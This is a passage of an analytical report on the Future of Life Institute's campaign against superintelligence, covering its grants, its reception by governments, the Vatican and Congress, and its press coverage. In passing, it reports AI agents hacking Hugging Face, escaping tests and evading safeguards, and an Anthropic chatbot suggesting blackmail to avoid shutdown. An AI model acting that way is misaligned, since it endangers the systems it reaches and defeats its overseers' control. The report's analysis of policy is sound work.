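Even then, a match would not prove that the institute had bought anyone's support. In 2024 it gave $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded, and he signed the Statement on Superintelligence the next year. But Russell had been warning about the dangers of AI for a decade, and funders usually support people who already agree with them. The institute could still help readers judge by marking its grantees on the declaration's website.

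### The offer to a far-right outlet's foundation

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that the institute learned of the newspaper's positions only while vetting the grant, a few months after making the offer, and immediately revoked it.

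If his account is correct, the vetting worked before any money was paid. But the institute had made the offer before finding out basic facts about the newspaper, which is hard to excuse for a charity with so much money. It had grown very quickly, and at the end of 2021 it had just four employees to look after assets of $537 million. The affair is much better evidence of careless grantmaking than of sympathy for the far right. Such sympathy would be hard to reconcile with the institute's later alliances with labor unions and progressive groups.

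## How have policymakers responded?

The institute can pay for polls and ads, but only governments can prohibit superintelligence or make AI companies liable for harm. Officials listen to it more than they did when it published the pause letter in 2023. Some now work with it, and many world leaders agree that people must stay in control of AI. But by December 2026 no government had adopted its limits on AGI or superintelligence. The closest attempt was a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in September.

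Policymakers' responses are graded on four levels, from lowest to highest: hearing the institute out, working with it, adopting its language of human control, and adopting its limits. The table gives the highest level each response reached, signs that the institute influenced the response, and other likely causes.

| Response | Highest grade | Sign of the institute's influence | Other likely causes |
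|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate forum, October 2023 | Hearing | Schumer invited it | Public interest after ChatGPT |
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Hearing, with one request granted | It lobbied on general-purpose AI from 2021 | ChatGPT; other groups' lobbying |
| Florida order, March 2026 | Working together | The governor chose it as a partner | His existing plans for AI laws |
| Joint call by world leaders, September 2026 | Language | None visible | AI systems hacking real targets |
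| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Limits, but only in a bill | Both sponsors spoke at its assembly | Fear of job losses |
| Vatican meeting, October 2026 | Working together, with similar language | It helped organize the meeting | The pope's earlier teaching |
| Burnham's proposal, November 2026 | Language | None visible | Fear of AI that improves itself |

The grades measure how closely a response matches the institute's program, not how much effect it has. The EU law binds companies, but the bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

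### A hearing in Washington and a law in Brussels

In fall 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums on AI and invited the institute to one in October. Tegmark's statement to the forum, which separated controllable systems from uncontrollable ones, was an early version of the case for tool AI. Schumer also invited Marc Andreessen, who later helped fund the AI industry's main super PAC, so the invitation was not an endorsement. The senators who ran the forums published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI and did not propose a pause or a limit on compute.

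The institute had more success in Brussels. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their intended use, with strict requirements for uses such as hiring and policing. A model like GPT-3 has no single purpose, so a small company that used one to screen job applicants might have faced the strict rules while the model's developer faced none.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems directly, and the version that became law in 2024 does. Developers of these systems generally have to document how their models work. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

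The institute was making this argument in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous, which suggests that it had some influence. But ChatGPT's release probably did more to persuade legislators, and other groups wanted the same change. The outcome was also still uncertain late in the negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

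The Act is the most consequential response in the table, since regulators can fine companies that break it. But it lets developers that follow the rules train models of any size. Aguirre's 2025 essay uses the same figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, as the point at which companies must report a model, so the law may have influenced that part of the institute's program.

### Working with Florida

On March 9, 2026, five days after the launch of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Communications* page lists two planned products: a curriculum for training crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

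This is the clearest case of a government working with the institute, but the institute may not have changed the governor's mind, because DeSantis had already proposed his own AI legislation in December 2025. Florida also had a well-known example of the problem, since Megan Garcia, the mother whom the institute quoted when it launched its ad campaign, lives there.

The work is modest. Neither product restricts what companies may build, and most companion apps count as tool AI under the institute's own test. Still, a trained counselor might recognize that a chatbot has been encouraging a caller to self-harm, which could save a life. The form could matter more in the long run, because if thousands of families report similar harms, Florida's legislators will have better grounds for requiring companies to test chatbots before release, the first step in Tegmark's plan.

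Governments have also worked with the Future of Life Institute on autonomous weapons. According to the institute, it sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged countries to start negotiating a treaty in November.

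The institute supported an effort that others were already leading. In *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee point out that they first called for such rules three years earlier.

### "Machines are tools, not persons"

The institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, held a meeting on AI at the Vatican on October 30, 2026. The meeting let the Vatican's AI commission question experts, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). At a small private session, Tegmark made recommendations for the commission. Russell, Marcus and Valérie Pisano, who leads the research institute Mila, also spoke. The group then met Pope Leo XIV, who gave a short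 speech.

*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Pope Leo's five main points, several of which resemble the institute's positions. Leo said that "machines are tools, not persons" and warned against giving them legal personhood, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration also opposes. He wanted people to oversee every decision about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one that nobody can adequately foresee or control.

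Some of the resemblance is superficial. When Leo calls machines tools, he means that they have no experiences, feelings or moral understanding. He would presumably say the same of a superintelligent agent, whereas the institute uses "tool AI" to distinguish some machines from others. Leo also objects to racing because he fears that people who think only about the finish line will forget those left behind, while Aguirre argues that even the winner would lose. Leo said that people must sometimes reject an application of AI, but none of his five points asks for a ban on superintelligence or a limit on compute.

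Leo had probably reached most of these views without the institute's help. He cited his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in all five points. The Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reports that within days of his election in 2025, he named AI as the biggest challenge facing humanity. In 2024, his predecessor, Francis, had asked G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

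The Future of Life Institute was also learning from the Vatican, and covered the church's work in a September 2025 newsletter, *AI at the Vatican*. In 2026 it introduced the Vatican's encyclical to subscribers with the line "Humanity must never be replaced or surpassed", which is close to its own complaint about a race to replace people.

Pope Leo XIV is much less alarmed than some of the people he met. Russell said AI developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed in building superhuman machines, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. The Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* reports that a month earlier, on a flight from France, Leo had told reporters that the prospect of AI destroying humanity did not keep him up at night. But he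 also said "we can't just sit back", as quoted in the headline of Dulle's *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026).

The institute may gain more from the meeting later. Leo thought the most urgent need was for international institutions that could put agreed principles into practice, and Aguirre has a detailed plan for such an institution. If the Vatican's commission adopted some of Tegmark's recommendations, that would be better evidence of the institute's influence than the pope's speech.

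### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, with more than 650 participants by its own count. The event aimed to persuade Congress to act faster on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (Combs, 2026) reported that Democrats, Republicans and labor leaders would take part. Curi (2026) reported for Axios that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, would also take part.

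Sanders gave the most specific speech by an elected official. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He also asked Trump to use the following week's summit with Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Axios reported that the two governments instead set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents.

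Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for an end to the AI arms race. He appears to have borrowed from President Kennedy's June 1963 speech on nuclear weapons, since Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) highlights the line "We all still inhabit this small planet".

Kennedy's speech is a useful precedent for the institute. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Aguirre's plan also begins with an American pause, followed by an agreement. But an AI treaty would need much more intrusive monitoring, because training runs happen inside buildings, while atmospheric explosions spread radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far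 away.

Bannon, who holds no office, thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." Executive action is close to the first stage of Aguirre's plan.

Bannon also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, which would make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. Under Aguirre's plan, access to advanced chips is a reward for joining an agreement. If the United States had already cut off access, it could still offer to restore it, but China would have had more reason to build its own chips. Bannon and Sanders agreed that AI companies should slow down, but not on how to deal with China, the country most likely to catch up.

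### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before the Assembly and introduced it on September 23. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government has strict rules in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). It would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

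The bill goes further than the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which did not ask for a pause. It is closer to the institute's May 2024 position, which asked for one.

The institute may have encouraged the sponsors. Sanders held a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI a week before the Assembly, and Tegmark appears to have taken part. But Sanders had been moving in this direction for other reasons. He had called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, and he emphasized lost jobs at the Assembly.

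The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning the midterms. Even then, they would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and hold a vote, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but Sanders is still far from 60 votes.

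### World leaders at the UN

AI was a major subject when the UN General Assembly opened in New York the following week. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the events. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland wanted stronger controls. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

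Aguirre found the speeches inspiring but too vague. He said calls for pacing and coordination were welcome, but that the situation required "practical solutions". He then listed four measures he thought every country should enforce immediately.

The leaders' most concrete document was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement from that Monday. It starts from the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The table compares its requests with Aguirre's four measures.

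| Aguirre's measure | Closest request in the joint call |
|---|---|
| Licenses before a company develops or releases a system | Testing and independent evaluation before release |
| Liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives who cause serious harm | None |
| A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself | A possible international institution that brings states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds |
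| Excluding companies that fail basic safety requirements from a country's market | None |

The third row shows the difference best. If a model became able to improve itself, Aguirre's proposal would already have required its developer to stop. Under the joint call, governments would meet and might decide to stop the developer, but they haven't promised to. The call only asks countries to "explore" creating the institution.

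The institute overstated the call in two ways. It said that 22 countries had adopted it, but the original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. Other leaders could still sign, and the next day Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The headline on Aguirre's statement also refers to a "superintelligence race", though the joint call doesn't mention superintelligence or AGI.

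Neither the United States nor China was on the original list of signatories. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, may be the most important signatory for the institute's program, but the leaders didn't ask for any controls on chips or compute.

There is no sign that the institute was behind the call. The call's signatories attribute their concern to AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Those incidents would have alarmed many governments even without the institute.

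### "Excellent first steps"

Mark Brakel, the institute's global policy director, responded more warmly on September 28. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), he called the leaders' call for an international institution and a proposal by Amodei and Altman for on-site safety inspectors "excellent first steps". He also wanted countries to make companies limit AI that improves itself, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged.

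It is hard to defend Brakel's claim that heads of state had recognized "for the first time" that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone. The EU had already passed a binding law on AI, and in November 2023 governments including the United States and China had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England calling for international cooperation on AI's risks.

His main warning was that governments must not give AI companies a "liability shield" in return. If inspectors approved a model that later helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, a company with a shield could tell a court that it had passed the inspection and owed the hospital nothing. The company would then have less reason to look for dangers the inspectors had missed.

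Aguirre's own plan includes a limited version of this bargain, in which a developer whose system passed a safety audit would escape strict liability. The hospital could still sue, but it would have to show the developer was at fault. The institute's objection therefore makes more sense against a complete liability shield than against lesser legal benefits for companies that accept inspection.

Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. The joint call's signatories could meet this demand more easily than his others, because they want an institution able to "enable verification" and could pay for the research without waiting for either country to join.

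### Burnham's compact

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

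Burnham shares the institute's most urgent worry, warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. But he did not propose banning superintelligence. The institute wants binding rules immediately, while he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

The G20 has an advantage over the September call because its members include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. But it usually works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or refuse to sign. Burnham may have to choose between a compact that includes both countries and one that asks them to change what they do.

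His words are weak evidence of the institute's influence. By the time he spoke, the pope, 20 governments and the presidents of the United States and China had endorsed some form of human control over AI. Most AI executives would probably endorse it too. Support for human control is now so common that a leader can express it without taking a position on AGI.

### Washington's objections

Trump has at times expressed views similar to the institute's. When an interviewer asked him in April 2026 whether AI needed a "kill switch", he said "there should be" one. In May the White House announced a working group on AI. Aguirre called that an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", though a working group doesn't commit a government to regulate anything.

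At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the institute. That would rule out the agency that Aguirre's plan ends with, but not necessarily a deal with China. Two months later, Trump agreed with Xi that some joint guardrails were needed. The institute therefore has a better chance of persuading him to make a deal with China than to support a new global body.

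US officials who have responded to the institute's own proposals have mostly been critical. Krishnan, the White House adviser, dismissed the Statement on Superintelligence, and officials had similarly resisted the pause letter in 2023. At a Senate hearing on military AI that April, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who later helped run Schumer's forums, said pausing while competitors leapt ahead was the greater risk. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May that he did not support a six-month pause because potential adversaries would not stop.

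Rounds and Sherman had a strong case against the pause letter, which called for every lab to stop but included no way to bring in Chinese companies or check what they were doing. The institute's later proposals partly address this, since Aguirre's plan includes both monitoring and a treaty, but they won't satisfy an official who expects China to cheat.

The most important question for that official is how quickly inspectors could discover a secret project. The United States would risk little by signing if inspectors could reliably find a hidden cluster within weeks, long before 100,000 H100s could reach Aguirre's training cap. But if they needed a year, China could finish a prohibited model before anyone noticed. The verification hardware that Brakel wants governments to fund is therefore the part of the institute's program most likely to change opponents' minds.

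## How has the press covered the campaign?

Reports on the Future of Life Institute's three best-known documents have usually led with their supporters: Elon Musk in March 2023, Prince Harry in October 2025, and an alliance of political opponents in March 2026. Reporters have written much less about the institute's preference for tool AI than about its opposition to superintelligence. They have also examined how the institute spreads its message, including its payments to online video creators.

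The table summarizes 14 English-language reports, four or five on each document. The sample is small and shows only how some outlets presented the campaign.

| Document | What usually came first | Tools | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Musk | Tool AI was not yet part of the campaign | Prominent in follow-up reports |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prince Harry, often alongside Steve Bannon | Brief mentions in three of the five reports | None in the Associated Press, AFP or Semafor reports |
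| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The unusual alliance | None in The Verge's long report | None in The Verge's long report |

### Famous names first

All five reports on the pause letter named Musk in the headline. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) and The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* put Wozniak second. The Reuters headline, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, named both Musk and the risks. The Verge's *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* moved quickly to the race between AI labs and the need for independent regulators. The South African outlet Daily Maverick printed the letter itself under the institute's byline, but added Musk's name to the headline, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023).

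Musk's support brought the letter attention but also made it easier to attack. When Reuters reported that some researchers cited in the letter objected to it, the headline called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign".

In October 2025 Prince Harry replaced Musk as the focus of the coverage. The Associated Press ran *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), and Fortune ran a version with a headline about banning superintelligence "before it destroys the world". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025) paired him with a scientist, and Gizmodo paired him with Bannon. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) named him in its first sentence. Of these reports, only Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) gave the demand before naming its supporters.

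Several of these reports came from news agencies, whose stories run in many outlets. China Daily Asia, for example, carried the Bloomberg story. So a few reporters' choices about what to put first reached readers around the world.

The institute invited this kind of coverage by recruiting celebrities. Tegmark told O'Brien that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and that he wanted to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. Celebrities suit that aim because a stigma depends more on who disapproves of something than on their reasons.

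But some coverage distorted the demand. Semafor described a ban on "research that could lead to" superintelligence and left out both conditions for lifting it, so its readers could easily have thought the institute wanted to end a field of research permanently. Bloomberg's opening described a ban lasting until companies could deploy the technology safely, although the Statement also covers development. O'Brien avoided both problems by quoting the demand in full.

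None of the Associated Press, AFP and Semafor reports quoted an opponent of the Statement, though O'Brien himself raised a serious doubt. He pointed out that AI companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, and that mathematicians had recently ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for saying ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found existing answers. Tegmark agreed that a lot of AI was overhyped, but said the technology had still advanced faster than most people predicted. According to Mowshowitz, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis thirteen months later, which supports Tegmark's answer more than O'Brien's example.

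### What The Verge added

In March 2026, press coverage focused on the alliance itself. Dawn's headline said that "left, right and faithful" had united, and Attack of the Fanboy retold The Verge's account of political opponents meeting in secret. TechCrunch's headline was about the alliance's "roadmap" and whether anyone would listen.

The Future of Life Institute describes only briefly how the coalition formed, mentioning the workshops and the New Orleans meeting. Aguirre calls the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley, which makes it sound spontaneous.

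Nguyen's report in The Verge shows how much organizing the institute did to build the coalition. Participants told her that Tegmark had invited them. Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers said her union had spent a lot of time talking to Tegmark over several months. This organizing does not make the participants' concerns less sincere.

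Allen told the group that nobody can "engineer a pro-human movement" and that they could only inspire one. He doubted that any amount of money or media would be enough.

Nguyen also reports that the institute worked with a firm called Tavern Research on its February poll, a detail missing from the published results. She says the most popular principle in the declaration won 80% support, but that figure matches the poll's question about two bundles of ideas, not its ratings of individual principles.

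The report is sympathetic to the institute, which it calls "one of the most authoritative voices in the world of AI safety". It quotes an ally who accuses Altman and Musk of contempt for ordinary people's welfare, but includes no reply from either man. At least one of the declaration's supporters, the Institute for Family Studies, was happy with the coverage and reposted the opening of Nguyen's article on its website.

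### "Doomers"

The campaign's harshest critics on the left think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already do. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, hosts a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In May 2026 they mocked a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Tegmark, calling it the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*).

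Supporters of the AI industry more often attack the money behind the warnings. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that wealthy backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had manufactured the distrust in a $1 billion plot. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI.

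Weiss-Blatt has evidence for a narrower claim, that at least some groups concerned about existential risk have coordinated what they say and the institute has paid for it. She reports that the institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among these groups. The center and the institute both argue that superintelligence won't cure cancer, and readers of the center's argument would want to know about the grant.

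But the public may not have absorbed the coordinated message. A Washington Post investigation from April 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety. The foundation found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and the effect on relationships. If rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would probably worry more about what worries the donors.

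Opponents also accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. That charge fits the Future of Life Institute poorly, especially since November, when its statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicized the attack on the company.

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed inflammatory language from doomers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction. The institute didn't write the book, and nothing in the Inquirer's report connects the attacker to its campaign.

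### What does the institute pay creators?

The Washington Post's investigation was mainly about groups other than the Future of Life Institute. It began at a Berkeley event for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. It also described ControlAI, a British nonprofit that sponsors popular YouTube channels. Campaigners pay creators who already have an audience because those creators reach far more people. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had attracted just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration attracted 1.6 million.

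The institute has run its own program, the Digital Media Accelerator, since 2025. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the Post that the program had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is as much as the institute's advertising in North Carolina cost. A full year of spending at that rate would average $40,000 per project, but the actual average may be quite different because the form gives only planned spending.

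The Future of Life Institute describes its *Digital Media Accelerator* as a program for creators who already have a following and can explain AI's risks to new audiences. They might make a YouTube series, a daily TikTok news channel, a podcast or a newsletter about safety research. The institute especially wants people who will keep covering the subject in their regular work.

Creators must disclose the institute's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", so a YouTuber could announce the grant at the start of a video or mention it only in a description that most viewers never open. The rule doesn't specify whether someone with a grant for a whole channel has to mention it in every video. The page also doesn't list the recipients, so viewers can't check whether a creator has failed to disclose a grant.

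In 2025 the institute also offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos, stories, infographics and other media about Aguirre's essay, according to a listing for the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*. Because the essay contains the fullest case for tool AI, the contest promoted the idea more directly than the institute's television ads did.

Disclosure seems to have been worse on the industry's side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 people on X who were likely paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, and says most of their posts did not reveal a sponsor. One of the few posts that revealed a sponsor named Build American AI, the industry's advocacy group. Obsolete quotes a WIRED investigation that found marketing agencies offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's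 warnings about China.

### Does the money change the message?

Video platforms reward alarming content, whoever funds it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't say that the institute funded Spartz, but the creators the institute does fund face the same temptation to use alarming titles.

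Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a sponsored post with ControlAI but told the Post that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views.

The Post states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species", but cites no survey. It also refers only to "imminent" danger, while the institute mainly warns about systems that companies have not built yet. The Post disclosed in the same article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

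Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* looked at a similar program in summer 2026, a month-long camp that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly funded. Marc Andreessen had called such efforts a "grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", although his own investment firm had just run an eight-week program for content creators. When the reporter asked whether the camp was making a paid movement look like a popular one, most participants shrugged, but one agreed that it technically was.

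The organizers said creators could argue against taking extinction seriously, or ignore AI altogether. The reporter watched hundreds of their videos and saw none that made that argument. The organizers had chosen the creators, who lived among people who shared their fear, so nobody had to order them to agree. The institute's accelerator could produce similar agreement through its choice of which applications to fund.

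Transformer has a conflict of interest because its publisher, Tarbell, is a grantee of the institute. Tarbell also trains journalists and pays for them to work at major newsrooms. There is no evidence that the institute's money has influenced their reporting, but news organizations that host these journalists should tell readers who pays them.

### Do readers hear about tools?

In 2026 journalists mostly turned to the institute for warnings and criticism of AI companies, and the institute made this easy by commenting quickly on the news. Aguirre responded to the UN speeches on September 24, the day after the last of them, and the institute published its attack on Anthropic the same day *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out. An October interview with Tegmark in the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera was headlined with the claim that AI was "already out of control", according to L'Italiano's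 *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026). NPR's headline on the institute's September assembly was about Sanders and Bannon sharing a stage.

News reports usually mention tool AI to reassure readers that the institute doesn't oppose all AI. Gizmodo wrote that signers of the 2025 Statement were "not against AI". O'Brien quoted the Statement's introduction on the benefits of tools, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt's wish for "specific AI tools" to cure diseases and strengthen national security. Near the end of its report, AFP quoted Aguirre saying that many people want powerful tools for science and medicine. None of these passages explained what makes an AI system a tool, or which systems companies would have to stop building.

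The institute is partly responsible for coverage that leaves out tools, because neither the sentence people signed in 2025 nor the 33 principles of 2026 mentions them. Its accelerator page presents tool AI as the way to a secure and prosperous future, but the topics it has prioritized since September are the race to replace people, harmful incidents and loss of control. The institute asks creators to discuss an alternative only for the first topic, and the page calls that alternative "a more pro-human path".

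A longer conversation can reveal more agreement than headlines suggest. In *Etzioni on AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) describes his video debate with Tegmark for the New York Post. He calls Tegmark a "doomer", and they disagreed about whether the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test that summer had gone rogue or whether people had made a mistake. But both thought that companies could not regulate themselves and that an AI system should have only the access it needs for its job. Restricting access would limit what a system can do on its own, which is much of what the institute means by building tools.
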